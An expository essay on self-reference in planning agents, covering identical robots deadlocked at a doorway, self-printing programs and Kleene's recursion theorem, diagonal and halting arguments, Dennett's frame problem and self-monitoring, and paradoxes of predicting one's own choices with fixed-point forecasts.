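# Self-reference in planning agents that model themselves, their copies and one another

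## What does it mean for a planner to model itself?

A planning agent, or planner, chooses an action by predicting what each available action would cause. Chess engines and delivery robots are planners, and so is a person deciding whether to carry an umbrella. Whatever the planner uses to predict is its world model, which can be a simulation, a set of sentences from which it draws conclusions, or a probability distribution over what may happen. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) starts from the simplest formal version, in which a function f scores every action and the planner returns the action with the highest score, written arg max f(a).

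Most world models leave out the planner. A car's navigation map, for example, shows roads and traffic but not the navigation system itself. This does no harm when the planner is separate from the world it acts on, but it matters when the planner is embedded in that world and its behaviour affects the outcome. A planner that will choose again tomorrow has to predict that choice, and one that deals with a copy (a second agent running the same program) has to predict something that reasons exactly as it does. In both cases the world model needs a self-model, the part that represents the planner. The predictions then become self-referential, meaning that they are directly or indirectly about the planner itself.

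Unlike ordinary predictions, predictions of this kind can loop forever, contradict themselves, or lead a planner to take the worse of two options. Much of the mathematics behind these failures dates from the 1930s, when Kurt Gödel, Alfred Tarski, Stephen Kleene and Alan Turing worked out what sentences and programs can and cannot do when they refer to themselves.

A planner can predict an agent, including itself, in three ways. The first is to run the agent's program on the situation it will face and read off the answer. This is exact, but it takes about as long as the agent itself takes, and it never finishes if the agent doesn't. The second is to prove what the program will output by reasoning from its text. Demski and Garrabrant discuss an agent that does this, searching for proofs about how much money each of its actions would yield. A short proof can establish a result that would take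 years to reach by running the program, though sometimes there is no proof to find. The third is to learn a summary of how the agent behaves and extrapolate from it, which takes little computation but is sometimes wrong.

In *My Short Course on Machine Self-Reference*, the computer scientist John Case gives a human example of such a summary: "I'm grumpy, upon arising, 85% of the time." He contrasts this with a low-level self-model, which for a machine is its complete wiring diagram or program text. He considers the low-level model more basic because a machine may be able to prove the higher-level facts from its full text, given a strong enough mathematical theory.

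### Two robots at a doorway

Two robots arrive at the same moment on opposite sides of a doorway that is wide enough for only one. Each can go or wait. Suppose a robot scores 10 for passing first and 8 for passing second. If both wait, both score 0, and if both go, they collide and each loses 100. Each robot's best action is the opposite of the other's, so each has to predict what the other will do. The robots are exact copies that run the same program with the same internal state, and their cameras show them the same scene.

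Suppose the first robot predicts what the other will do by running the other's program. Both robots have the same program, and it begins by simulating the robot across the doorway, so each simulation starts another and none ever returns an answer. This endless chain of models within models is called a regress, and it leaves both robots standing still.

Proof looks more promising, because it is easy to prove that robots with the same program and the same inputs will do the same thing. But this only turns the question "what will the other robot do?" into "what will I do?", which the robot was already trying to settle. If it uses the fact anyway, and compares both going (−100) with both waiting (0), it waits, and so does the other robot.

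Now suppose each robot relies on a learned summary, a record showing that robots of this model go with frequency p. Going is worth 10(1 − p) − 100p and waiting is worth 8p, so a robot should go if p is below 10/118, or about 8.5%. Both robots have the same record and do the same calculation, so if p is 5%, both go and crash, and if p is 20%, both wait. Robots that remember only the last encounter do no better, because both go after an encounter in which both waited, and both wait after one in which both went.

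This problem also arises in robotics. Chandra, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Robot Navigation in Social Mini-Games*, survey navigation in doorways, corridors and blind corners, and report that robots with identical incentives and information can deadlock or oscillate unless something breaks the symmetry. This happens because there is more than one collision-free solution and the robots have no basis for choosing the same one.

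Lehmann and Rabin proved a theorem about the underlying difficulty in *On the Advantages of Free Choice* (1981). They considered identical philosophers around a table, with one chopstick between each pair of neighbours, who each need two chopsticks to eat. If the philosophers follow the same deterministic rules, start in the same state and have no central coordinator, no set of rules can guarantee that anyone ever eats. In the proof, the philosophers act one at a time, in order around the table. If their situations are symmetric at the start of a round, they are symmetric again at the end. Since the philosophers can never all be eating at once, none of them eats. Lehmann and Rabin's remedy was to have each philosopher choose at random which chopstick to pick up first, which reduces the probability of permanent deadlock to zero. A random delay before moving would serve the same purpose for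 the robots.

Other methods break the tie differently. In *GameChat* (2025), the robots talk, and the one going to a hospital goes ahead of the one going to a grocery store. *LIVEPOINT* (2025) widens a tiny existing difference in the robots' speeds and proves that guaranteed passage requires a factor of at least two. All of these methods make the two robots different, which leaves little to predict, but they don't make either robot better at predicting a copy in its own situation.

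### A complete self-description

Case rejects the argument that no machine can contain a complete model of itself. According to that argument, if a machine M contained a complete model of M, the model would have to contain a model of the model, and so on without end, but no machine has infinitely many parts. If the argument were sound, missing information might explain the failure at the doorway, since no robot could contain a full description of itself, or therefore of its copy.

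A machine can avoid this problem by producing a description of itself when needed, instead of carrying the finished description inside it. Case imagines a robot with a transparent front, facing a mirror and a writing board. The robot sees its mechanism in the mirror and copies it onto the board part by part, correcting for the reversal. It can then do any computation on the contents of the board, which now include its complete design. Case explains on a web page, *Machine Self-Reference*, that the copy is outside the robot, so nothing has to contain itself.

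Programs do not have mirrors, but they can manage without. Here is a complete program in the language Python that prints its own text:

```
c = 'c = %r; print(c %% c)'; print(c % c)
```

The part between quotation marks is data, a template of the whole program with a gap, marked %r, where the template itself belongs. (Python uses a doubled percent sign to write a single one inside a template.) The part after the first complete statement is an instruction to fill the gap with the template, in quotation marks, and print the result. The template is 21 characters long and the program is 41. The template doesn't have to contain itself, because the gap and the program's rule for filling it are enough to determine every character.

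The mathematician John von Neumann had found the same arrangement in the 1940s, for machines that build machines. His 1948 lecture *The General and Logical Theory of Automata* describes a constructor A, which builds whatever an instruction describes; a copier B, which duplicates any instruction; and a controller C. The controller first has A build a new machine from the instruction. It then has B copy the instruction, puts the copy into the new machine, and releases that machine. If the instruction describes A + B + C, the whole machine reproduces, including its instruction.

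The machine uses its blueprint twice, once as instructions to follow and once as an object to copy without interpreting it. The blueprint describes only the machine and not itself, which avoids the regress. The machine exists before anyone writes the blueprint and does not change when the blueprint is inserted, so von Neumann saw "no vicious circle" in the design. Pesavento, in *von Neumann's Self-Reproducing Machine*, describes an implementation that uses its tape in both ways. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, match the parts of a self-printing program to the parts of von Neumann's machine.

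Printing is only one thing to do with one's own text. Replace `print` in both places by some other function, with its definition written into the template as well, and that function receives the full text of the program it is part of. This is in essence Kleene's recursion theorem. For every program p that takes two inputs, there is a program e such that running e on any input x gives the same result as running p on the text of e together with x:

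e(x) = p(e, x)

Here p stands for any use one might make of self-knowledge, and e is a program that makes that use of its own text. One of Case's examples is a program that outputs 1 when its input is an exact copy of its own text and 0 otherwise. In natural programming languages, the extra running time needed for self-knowledge grows only in proportion to the length of p.

The theorem extends to groups of programs. *Bootstrapping Mutual Attestation with Kleene's Second Recursion Theorem* (Imamura, 2026) applies it to servers that must check one another's software before they exchange secrets. Imamura gives two programs, A and B, the same block of data, a template of the pair, from which each can rebuild the other's source code byte for byte. The more obvious method is to write into each program a fingerprint of the other, a short code computed from its text. That would require endless updates,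 because adding B's fingerprint to A changes A, so B needs a new fingerprint of A, which changes B in turn. With the shared template, even two different robots at a doorway could each have the other's complete program. The identical robots already do, because they run the same program and each has its own.

### Describing oneself and foreseeing oneself

A planner that has its own text still has to find out what the text does. If it tries to do this by rebuilding the text and running it, the running copy does the same, and so on forever. The template prevents this regress in the description but not in the execution. Zhang and colleagues avoid it by capping the self-simulation at a fixed number of steps. This guarantees that the program finishes, but if the program spends its opening steps simulating itself, the simulation will mostly cover the start of another self-simulation.

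That problem affects one method of prediction, and another method works well for many programs. If every path through a short program ends in "wait", a reader can see what it will do without running it. The diagonal argument is stronger because it covers every method. It shows that no predictor is right about all agents, since some agent can consult the prediction and do the opposite.

The argument gets its name from a table. Take three programs, each of which reads the text of a program and answers "go" or "wait":

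| | reads A | reads B | reads C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | go | wait | go |
| **B** | wait | wait | go |
| **C** | go | go | go |

The diagonal entries, where each program reads its own text, are go, wait, go. Reversing them gives the new row wait, go, wait. This row differs from A in the first column, from B in the second and from C in the third, so it matches none of them. In *A Survey on Lawvere's Fixed-Point Theorem*, Higuchi (2025) works through a table of this size and points out that a larger one would not help, since the reversed diagonal would still differ from each added row at that row's diagonal entry.

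Now suppose that somebody has written a perfect predictor, which takes the text of any program and returns what the program will do. With it one could write a program that produces the reversed diagonal, and this program would need a row of its own, in which it would have to differ from itself. The shortest way to see the contradiction is to write the troublesome program down. It is a counterpredictive agent, one that does the opposite of whatever the predictor returns about it:

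```
def robot():
    text = own_text()
    if predict(text) == "go":
        return "wait"
    return "go"
```

The second line is legitimate because Kleene's theorem guarantees that a program can obtain its own text. The robot waits if `predict` returns "go" and goes if it returns "wait", so both answers are wrong. If `predict` never returns, it has also failed.

Which of these happens depends on how the predictor works. A predictor that runs the text gets stuck, because the text calls the predictor again. One that searches for a proof, in a system that proves only truths, searches forever, because the robot would do the opposite of whatever was proved, making it false. One that relies on a learned summary answers promptly but incorrectly. These failures require the robot to have access to the prediction. An observer who runs the robot on a separate computer and keeps the result private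 can predict its decision correctly, if it reaches one.

The same argument applies to the halting problem, which is to find a method that can tell whether any given program will eventually stop or run forever. Turing showed in 1936 that there is no such method. Strachey (1965) gave a very short proof in a letter to *The Computer Journal*. Suppose a function T returns True for every program that stops and False for every program that does not. Strachey's program P applies T to P, loops forever if the answer is True, and stops if the answer is False. T is wrong about P either way, so T cannot exist. Boyer and Moore (1982), in *A Mechanical Proof of the Unsolvability of the Halting Problem*, had a computer check a proof of the theorem.

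The theorem rules out a single method that works for every program, but many individual programs are still easy to judge. A planner with a timer that forces a decision after ten seconds will certainly stop, though the timer does not help it predict which decision it will make.

The robots at the doorway have this trouble too, although nobody designed them to defy predictions. Each goes if it predicts that the other will wait, and waits if it predicts that the other will go. Their program is the five-line program with the other robot's text in place of the robot's own in the second line. Since the two texts are identical, the programs are the same. A deterministic robot that follows this rule therefore cannot correctly predict its exact copy, even with a complete description of both robots and however fast its computer is.

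## Why did Dennett think a planner cannot foresee its own actions?

The diagonal argument most obviously applies to programs built to defy predictions and to robots that meet their copies. The philosopher Daniel Dennett thought the problem was more general. He argued that any planner with limited time must treat its own future actions as open, because it cannot predict them in detail. He made this argument in a 1984 Oxford talk, "A Route to Intelligence: Oversimplify and Self-monitor", which appeared in print only in 2022. A Slovak translation, *Cesta k inteligencii*, followed in 2024.

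Dennett asked how to design a robot that can look after its own interests in the real world. Planning helps because a bad idea can fail in the planner's world model, where it does no damage. In *Cognitive Wheels* (1984), Dennett borrowed from Karl Popper to say that you preserve yourself by "letting your hypotheses die in your stead". In *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* (1995), he called agents that do this Popperian creatures. Skinnerian creatures, one level below, have to try an action in the world to find out whether it works.

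### What a planner can afford to track

A planner can always collect more information and think longer, but events set deadlines. Dennett called this Hamlet's problem. A planner that tried to keep up with everything would never act, so its designer has to decide in advance what it will ignore. Dennett sorted the features of the world into four classes.

The designer treats some features of the environment as fixed. The planner does not represent these features, and it works well as long as they stay fixed. Human vision, for example, relies on the assumption that moving things have rigid parts, as arms do, so it can quickly predict where they will go next. Other features change in ways that make no difference to the planner's welfare, so the planner ignores them. An anteater eats ants by the batch and does not track any single ant, whereas a bird that catches insects in flight has to track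 each one. The bird's eyes sample the scene so fast that a film would look to it like a series of stills.

The remaining features both change and matter. Many are trackable, which means the planner can sample how they have been changing and extrapolate. Dennett's examples include moving objects, food supplies, the inflation rate and other people's trustworthiness. He calls the rest chaotic, meaning that the planner cannot predict them with the effort it is prepared to spend, not that they are random in the physicist's sense.

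The planner can at best list the states a chaotic feature may turn out to be in, for example A, B or C. These states need not be equally likely. They are possible as far as the planner knows, which philosophers call epistemic possibility. The list gets shorter as the planner learns more.

Dennett's 1984 book on free will, *Elbow Room*, uses an example to show how much this kind of possibility depends on the observer. Astronomers calculate that a meteoroid will hit North America on Tuesday. Shortly before the predicted impact, they notice a second meteoroid, which knocks the first off course, and everyone says that it prevented a catastrophe. The second meteoroid had been on its path all along. If the astronomers had seen both at the start, they would have predicted a miss and nobody would have worried.

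Dennett counts a planner's own actions among the open possibilities. He says a planner can try to track other agents to anticipate their decisions, but cannot do the same for itself in detail, for logical reasons he considers well known. He explains these only briefly, giving the halting problem as an example and identifying the danger as an infinite regress of self-monitoring and analysis. A planner can still make rough predictions about itself. For example, Dennett could safely predict that at breakfast the next day he would decide to drink more than zero and fewer than four cups of tea.

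### Does the halting problem prove it?

The halting theorem rules out a method that can tell, for every program, whether it stops, but a planner that wants to predict itself has only one program to judge. For any one program, either a program that always prints "yes" or one that always prints "no" gives the correct answer to "does it stop?" The theorem doesn't prevent anyone from finding out which of the two is correct, though it doesn't help them do so.

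The halting theorem also assumes unlimited time and memory, which real planners don't have. A machine with n bits of memory has at most 2ⁿ states. If it receives no new input and returns to an earlier state, it will repeat the same cycle forever, so an observer with enough time and memory can always determine whether it stops. If a planner has a deadline, we already know that it will stop. The deadline doesn't tell us which action the planner will choose, but the halting theorem has no direct bearing on that.

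The regress is a better argument, and it doesn't need the theorem. Suppose a planner takes T steps to reach a decision, and suppose that part of this deliberation is an exact, step-by-step simulation of the very same deliberation. If it takes at least one step to simulate a step, the simulation takes at least T steps. The planner then needs at least one more step to use the result, so

T ≥ T + 1,

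which is impossible. A faster computer makes no difference, since it speeds up the deliberation and the simulation equally. (The physicist Seth Lloyd later proved a more general theorem about predicting one's own decisions.)

This covers only exact simulation of a decision in progress. A planner with a simple enough program can still predict its action from that program without simulating the decision. The diagonal argument shows that no such shortcut works for every planner, but most planners don't act contrary to forecasts of their own actions. A planner that ignores or follows the forecast can predict itself correctly.

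In the tea example, the obstacle is instead a lack of information. Tomorrow's decision about tea is a separate computation from tonight's prediction of it, so if the decision takes a second, the planner has all night to simulate it. But it doesn't know how thirsty it will be, how strong the tea will be or who else will be at the table. These are chaotic features in Dennett's sense, and they would make anyone else's choice at breakfast just as hard to predict. Self-reference is involved only if tomorrow's planner remembers the prediction and lets it affect the choice.

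Dennett therefore concludes more than his argument supports. A planner cannot finish an exact simulation of its own current deliberation, but it might still be able to predict some details of its actions, and might find them no harder to predict than a stranger's.

### Options without predictions

John McCarthy, a founder of artificial intelligence, also thought that a robot should treat its actions as open, but he did not rely on an impossibility proof. McCarthy (2000) pointed out that a program that decides by reasoning has not yet computed what it will do, so it should consider itself able to do anything that some sequence of its outputs would achieve.

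He made this precise with a definition of "can" that treats the world as a set of simple machines sending signals to one another. A machine can bring about a result if some choice of signals, put in place of its own output, would produce that result in the other machines. In one of his examples, machine 2 holds a number that starts at 0. At each step it adds the signal from machine 1 and twice the signal from machine 3. Machine 1 begins by sending 2 and machine 3 by sending 0, so the number jumps from 0 to 2. It never falls, so it will never be 1. Machine 1 can make the number 1, because it would have done so by sending 1 instead of 2, but it won't. Machine 3 cannot, because the 2 from machine 1 carries the number past 1 whatever machine 3 sends.

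Although the whole system is deterministic, the definition gives machine 1 an option that it does not take. McCarthy's *Review of The Intentional Stance and Elbow Room for AI* (1988) describes a robot of the sort he wanted to avoid, which has to paint a ceiling and a stepladder. It reasons that because it is deterministic, it will start with whichever job it is fated to do first, so there is nothing to decide. A better robot infers that it can do the jobs in either order, compares the results and paints the ceiling first to keep its feet clean. McCarthy wrote that this robot avoids paradox "because it doesn't have to predict its own actions".

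This seems a sounder basis for Dennett's claim than the halting problem, because it applies even to planners that are easy to predict. A chess program scores the legal moves one by one and has to treat them all as available until it finishes, but somebody who runs the same program from the same position on a second computer may already know the move. McCarthy (2002), in *Simple Deterministic Free Will*, describes a deterministic mechanism that chooses among options it generates using a theory in which more than one thing can happen.

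Dennett came to a similar view of "could have done otherwise". In *Who's Still Afraid of Determinism?* (Taylor and Dennett, 2010), he and the philosopher Christopher Taylor discuss a golfer who misses a short putt and insists that he could have holed it. They take him to mean that he holes it in some possible worlds very similar to the actual one. They see no good reason to count only worlds that are identical up to the moment of the stroke.

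However, McCarthy's definition has a weakness in the doorway case. Disconnecting one robot's output does not change its copy's output, so the robot appears able to do the opposite of whatever its copy does, even though the two will always act alike.

### Three robots and a bomb

Dennett told his best-known story about planning in *Cognitive Wheels*. A robot called R1 learns that its spare battery is in a room with a time bomb. The battery is on a wagon, so R1 plans to pull the wagon out, and does so before the bomb goes off. R1 knows that the bomb is on the wagon too, but fails to realise that pulling the wagon out will bring the bomb along.

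The designers build a successor, R1D1, that deduces the side effects of its plans. It has just proved that pulling out the wagon will not change the colour of the walls, and has started to prove that the wheels will turn more times than there are wheels, when the bomb explodes. Their next robot, R2D1, can tell relevant implications from irrelevant ones, but it sits outside the room doing nothing. When the designers shout at it, it answers that it is busy ignoring thousands of implications, putting each on a list as soon as it has found it to be irrelevant, and the bomb again explodes before it acts.

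R1 fails to see that a fact it already has is relevant to its plan, and a better model of itself would not help. R1D1 misses the important implication too, but it also reasons as if reasoning took no time. R2D1 shows this second fault more clearly. It has a test of relevance but uses up the available time applying it, so deciding what to deliberate about takes as much time as the deliberation it was meant to save.

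A timer would fix the neglect of time but not the problem of relevance. If R1D1 had to act after ten seconds, it would abandon its proof about the wheels, pull out the wagon and bring the bomb with it, just as R1 did. Dennett also imagines an R1D1 that knows the probability of every effect it could detect. It believes with probability 0.7864 that the wheels will make an audible noise, with probability 0.999996 that there will be no live elephants in the room, and with probability 0.997 that the bomb will stay on the wagon. It still has to find the belief about the bomb among all the others before the bomb goes off.

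Dennett calls this the frame problem. McCarthy and Patrick Hayes had introduced the term for a narrower problem, which arises when a planner predicts by logical deduction. Such a planner needs axioms for what an action leaves unchanged, for example that a blue block is still blue after the robot has moved another block. With 50 kinds of action and 100 properties, it could need 5,000 axioms. A general rule that blue things stay blue fails if the robot can paint. The planner could instead assume that nothing changes except what the description of the action mentions, but it would then repeat R1's mistake. It would predict that when Dennett carries a plate with a turkey sandwich to the table, the plate moves but the turkey stays in the kitchen.

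None of the three robots gets into a regress or contradicts itself, so the story gives little support to the claim that planners cannot foresee their own actions. It does support sorting the world into classes, because a planner has to ignore most of what it knows without examining it first. A robot whose designer had programmed it to ignore the colour of the walls would never have begun R1D1's proof. In 1984 Dennett thought that any good solution to the frame problem would include some way for the planner to notice what it was doing, though he did not claim to have solved the problem.

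### Tossing a coin and noticing a rut

When a planner has listed its options, it may find no reason to prefer one to another. Buridan's ass, in the old example, starves between two equally good piles of hay. Dennett would give the planner the equivalent of a coin to flip when it is stuck, such as a pseudo-random number generator. The coin also helps when the question is too complicated, since acting in time often matters more than acting in the best way. The psychologist Julian Jaynes speculated that ancient people cast lots and inspected entrails for much the same purpose, an idea that fascinated Dennett.

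A pseudo-random generator is a deterministic program whose output looks random. Taylor and Dennett discussed such programs in 2002, in passages that Information Philosopher's *Who's Afraid of Indeterminism?* reproduces. They imagine a computer that plays one chess game after another and uses a generator at its choice points. The games vary, but if somebody switches the computer off and restarts the program, it plays exactly the same series. They use the example to discuss determinism, not how one player predicts another, and argue that true randomness would add no worthwhile possibilities because pseudo-random output is so close to it that "no ordinary mortals can tell the difference".

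That is good enough for an ass between two piles of hay, but not for the robots at the doorway. Exact copies have generators in the same state, so if one robot's coin comes up heads, the other's does too, and they crash or wait as before. Lehmann and Rabin's remedy depends on independent random choices, so the robots would need separate sources of randomness, or at least generators that start from different numbers.

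A pseudo-random generator may also not be random enough if an opponent can predict it. In rock-paper-scissors, which Dennett discusses in *Intuition Pumps* (2013), a player who has worked out the other's generator can win every round. Information Philosopher makes a similar point about secret codes, which are easier to break if the key comes from a pseudo-random sequence than from quantum events.

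Dennett's other remedy is for the planner to monitor itself, though much less closely than full self-prediction would require. He once had a dog that loved to fetch tennis balls. When there were two balls on the lawn, it couldn't hold both, so it kept dropping one to pick up the other. The dog seemed to follow the rule that getting is better than keeping, and it never unlearned the rule, but it stopped after twenty or thirty swaps. It didn't have to know why, because some simple mechanism that responded to excessive repetition was enough.

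Dennett took a similar case from the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton. The Boltzmann machine, which Hinton developed with Terry Sejnowski, solves problems by a process that can be pictured as searching a landscape for its lowest point. It does badly in a ravine with steep sides and a floor that slopes gently towards that point. The steepest way down is nearly always across the ravine, so the machine goes back and forth between the sides. Hinton remarked that one would like the system to notice the repetition and try something else. Dennett thought that designers should keep the machine despite this weakness and add a supervisor to compensate. Twelve years later, in *Did HAL Commit Murder?*, Dennett (1996) expected that a chess computer with wider responsibilities would also need a layer of control that looked out for "obsessive ruts, oversights, and dead-ends".

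The halting problem applies to these supervisors. Turing's result means that no supervisor can catch every endless computation in every program without ever interrupting one that would have finished. A supervisor that uses little compute has to accept some mistakes, and may stop a computation one step before it succeeds. It also catches only the kinds of runaway computation it checks for. When two robots simulate each other, every new simulation is one level deeper than the last, so the computation never returns to an earlier state. A supervisor that looked for repeated states would therefore miss this regress, but counting levels would stop it quickly.

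### Ismael's ship

The dog's mechanism hardly amounts to a self-model. The philosopher Jenann Ismael (2006), in *Saving the Baby*, argues that Dennett gives self-models too small a role. She is criticising his general account of the self. On her reading of it, the brain has no central controller. Many subsystems together produce behaviour, much as termites build a mound without a plan. The running story that people tell themselves about what "I" think and do is a useful fiction that plays no part in controlling the body.

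Ismael's counterexample is a ship that steers by a map. The crew take readings, and a computer uses them to work out the ship's position and plot it on the map. The computer then compares the position with the destination, works out possible routes and issues a command, such as to head due north. The crew carry out the command, and the cycle begins again. Ismael supposes that the crew are automatons who understand nothing about where the ship is. Only the map then holds that information, and if it were wrong, the ship would go the wrong way.

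Ismael compares this with two other arrangements. In a termite colony, separate streams of information lead directly to separate responses, with no map. In the arrangement she attributes to Dennett, the brain uses resources to combine its information in a self-centred map, and even deliberates with it, but the result is only a story for other people, while subsystems that bypass the map produce behaviour. Ismael finds this implausible because structures that take resources to build and run rarely evolve unless they are useful. A map lets a system change course when its situation changes, without waiting for a new stimulus, and aim at places beyond the range of its senses. If the map also records the system's own past, the system can make promises and carry out long plans in stages.

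The ship has a self-model without the regress that worried Dennett. Its map shows the ship's position and heading, but not the computations that turn readings into positions or decisions into commands. Ismael notes that designers could add those computations to the map if the ship needed to regulate them. A self-model can therefore guide a planner's choices without containing a forecast of the next one.

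Ismael also questions whether a statement about one's own decision is a forecast. She compares the inner voice to a supreme court's spokesperson. Until the spokesperson announces a ruling, there are only the individual judges' opinions, and the announcement makes it true that the court has decided. Similarly, a planner that represents itself as heading north may be deciding to go north rather than predicting that it will.

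Ismael acknowledges that her objection applies to only part of what Dennett wrote. Elsewhere he calls the machinery behind the inner story a control centre, and in *Elbow Room* he says that a high degree of self-control requires the ability to represent one's own beliefs, desires and policies. The ship example shows only that a self-centred map can steer a system. How often the inner story steers a human being is a question for psychology, and Ismael agrees with Dennett that people deliberate much less than they think.

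## Can an agent predict a choice it has yet to make?

Ismael's ship may be deciding to head north rather than predicting that it will. Could it have predicted that decision before making it? Philosophers have argued over two versions of this question. The first is whether a predictor can always be right if it is part of a deterministic world, where the present state and the laws of nature fix everything that follows. The second is whether someone who is still deliberating can rationally assign a probability to each option.

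### Predictors that belong to the world they predict

In 1814 Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intellect that knew the laws of nature and the position and motion of every particle, and could calculate the entire future. Karl Popper argued in 1950 that no physical machine could do this, even if classical physics were true. The machine would have to predict itself, which requires up-to-date information about its own state, but recording that information changes the state. A self-printing program avoids this problem because it describes a fixed text rather than a changing memory. Popper also used Gödel's theorem that a consistent formal system of the usual kind cannot prove its own consistency. He inferred that a computer cannot always predict whether it will be able to answer questions about the consistency of its own information. This argument is weaker, because an engineer could make the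 computer's response predictable by having it return an error message to every such question.

Donald MacKay, the brain scientist from whom Dennett learned of the puzzle, argued in 1960 that no prediction binds the person who is told it. Suppose a scientist with a complete description of your brain predicts that you will choose tea, assuming you never hear the prediction. If you hear it and believe it, your brain changes and the calculation no longer applies. The scientist can redo the calculation to allow for your believing it, but the new prediction then applies only if you believe it, and you could reject it without making a mistake. MacKay's argument limits only what you have to accept about your future, because a prediction the scientist keeps private may still be correct.

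Scriven (1965), in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, described a "contrapredictive" chooser, who gains more from proving a predictor wrong than from getting the best option instead of the worst. For example, a driver who is refused insurance because of his record can see that the insurer expects another accident, and he might drive more carefully to prove the insurer wrong. A chooser who doesn't know what the predictor expects can pick at random among n options, which leaves the predictor a 1/n chance of being right. A better method is to work out the prediction and choose something else.

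Scriven's proof assumes that the chooser has all the information the predictor has, and can work out what it implies before having to choose. If the information implied that the chooser would take option A, the chooser would see this and take another option. The information therefore implies either a false prediction or none. Keeping the prediction secret doesn't help, because the information still doesn't imply a correct one. Scriven noted that a chooser with n options can defeat at most n − 1 predictors at once.

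David Lewis and J. S. Richardson replied in 1966 that the proof requires both the predictor and the chooser to finish their calculations, which may be impossible. For any given chooser there could be a predictor with enough time, and vice versa, but it doesn't follow that the two could both have enough time against each other. If the prediction takes p steps, a chooser who repeats it and then does the opposite needs more than p. But if the predictor can succeed only by following the chooser's reasoning step by step, it needs at least as many steps as the chooser, so the two requirements can't both be met. Scriven's assumptions therefore lead to a race like the regress at the doorway, which either side might win with a faster computer.

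*Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences* (Ismael, 2019) describes a box that flashes red when someone feeds it the prediction "green", and green when someone feeds it "red". If the predictor must reveal its answer to the box, it will be wrong no matter how much time it has. The box is easy to build and is compatible with determinism.

This seems puzzling, because in a deterministic world the past already fixes which light will flash. Stefan Rummens and Stefaan Cuypers resolved the puzzle in 2010 by separating predictors outside the universe from predictors within it. Write P for the prediction and A for the light that flashes, with 0 for green and 1 for red. The past fixes both P and A. A predictor outside the universe only has to name A, and naming it changes nothing. A predictor inside has to make P equal to A, which is an extra demand on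 two quantities that the past has already fixed. The box ensures that A = 1 − P, so a correct prediction would require

P = 1 − P,

and neither 0 nor 1 satisfies this.

Suppose the predictor prints 0 whenever it cannot find an answer. Anyone who knows this, including the predictor, can work out that the red light will flash. But the predictor cannot print that prediction, because printing 1 would make the green light flash instead. Determinism therefore guarantees that someone outside the universe could predict everything, but not that anyone inside could. Many predictions from inside still succeed because they hardly affect their subject, as with an astronomer's calculations, which do not noticeably move Jupiter.

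Ismael adds that a predictor inside the universe could not have Laplace's information anyway. According to special relativity, what happens here one second from now can depend on anything within 300,000 kilometres, the distance light travels in a second. Light from the edge of that region arrives only as the second ends, so nobody here can have all the relevant information in advance.

Syrakos (2024) argues in *Free will and the paradox of predictability* that missing information does not explain the paradox. He imagines a row of falling dominoes and a heavy block that you can put in one of two slots. In the first slot, the block holds up the last domino, and in the second, it lets the domino fall. You must announce your prediction by placing the block, where the first slot means "it will fall" and the second means "it will stand". Your prediction will be wrong even if you know everything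 about the dominoes. Syrakos then restates the task without the word "predict". You must either put the block where it holds the domino up and have the domino fall, or put it where the domino falls and have it stand. Nobody would be surprised to fail at this. He concludes that the paradox shows only that you cannot make a prediction while acting to refute it.

Syrakos also puts the predictor inside the system. A computer simulates the room it is in, including the mechanical arm it will use to place the block. When the simulation reaches the moment the arm moves, it needs the computer's prediction, which isn't finished. If the computer guesses that the domino will fall and carries on, the simulation shows the domino standing. If the computer then changes its guess to "stand", the simulation shows the domino falling, and so on without end.

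This seems right about determinism, because in all these cases the past still determines the outcome. However, the impossible task can arise without a philosopher's instructions. The robots at the doorway face it merely because each acts on its prediction of what another robot will do, and that robot does the same.

### Is it quicker to decide than to predict the decision?

The box defeats any predictor that has to reveal its answer, however fast it is. Lloyd (2013), in *A Turing test for free will*, proved a limit on the speed of prediction that applies to secret predictions too. He assumed that a computer could in principle simulate the decision-maker, as it can simulate the known laws of physics. He also assumed that each decision is yes or no, and that failing to answer by a deadline T counts as a no. The deadline may depend on the length of the descriptions of the decision-maker and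 the problem.

The proof uses the reversed diagonal from the table of programs, but adds a time limit. Suppose some method could predict any decision-maker's answer to any problem within the deadline. A decision-maker could then use the method to predict itself and do the opposite, like the counterpredictive robot. Reversing an answer takes almost no time, so this decision-maker would also meet the deadline, and the method would be wrong about it. Any method that works for every decision-maker must therefore sometimes take longer than T.

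Lloyd sums this up by saying that simulating your own decision takes longer than making it. The theorem is narrower, because it covers only methods that have to work for everyone and implies only that they are sometimes slow. Lloyd gives an example of a decision that was easy to predict. He and his wife often had lunch at a restaurant in Santa Fe, where he would study the menu for a long time, feeling that anything was possible, and then order the half plate of chile rellenos. His wife always knew he would, and she didn't need to simulate him because she had seen what he ordered on earlier visits.

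Ismael objects that computing time does not explain why people cannot foresee their own choices. Even if a simulation were quick, the person deciding could take its result into account and choose differently.

### Forecasts that survive publication

Not everyone who hears a prediction does the opposite, so a public forecast can change people's behaviour and still come true. Suppose 60% of a town will vote if nobody publishes a forecast. If people hear that turnout will be high, some decide that their vote hardly matters and stay at home, whereas a low forecast brings more people out. Say that after a forecast of x%, the turnout in per cent is

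f(x) = 80 − 0.5x.

If the local newspaper publishes a forecast of 60%, only 50% vote, and if it publishes 50%, 55% vote. When the forecast is x%, turnout is f(x) = 80 − 0.5x, so the forecast is right only if f(x) = x, which gives about 53.3%. A prediction that remains true after everyone has reacted to it is a fixed point. MacKay's point was that this forecast is true only because people believe it. If they all ignored it, 60% would vote.

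The newspaper could also find this fixed point by repeated correction. Starting from 60, it would get 50, 55, 52.5 and 53.75, and would keep getting closer. This doesn't always work. Suppose voters react three times as strongly, so that turnout is 140 − 1.5x for forecasts between 40% and 80%. The fixed point is now 56%, but repeated correction from 60 gives 50, 65 and 42.5, moving further from 56 each time. The newspaper can still forecast correctly by solving x = 140 − 1.5x.

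The economist Herbert Simon showed in 1954 that a correct public forecast of an election exists as long as the result varies continuously with the forecast. Suppose a turnout forecast of x% leads to an actual turnout of f(x)%. Turnout must be between 0% and 100%, so f(x) − x is at least zero when x is 0 and at most zero when x is 100. Since f is continuous, the difference must be zero for some x from 0 to 100, and that forecast is correct.

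If it does jump, there may be no fixed point. Suppose 70% vote after any forecast below 55%, and 40% vote after any other. Then every forecast below 55% is too low, and every forecast of 55% or more is too high. Ismael's box has the same problem, since it accepts only two predictions, "red" and "green", and each produces the other colour. There would be one fixed point if the colour didn't depend on the prediction, and two if it always matched the prediction.

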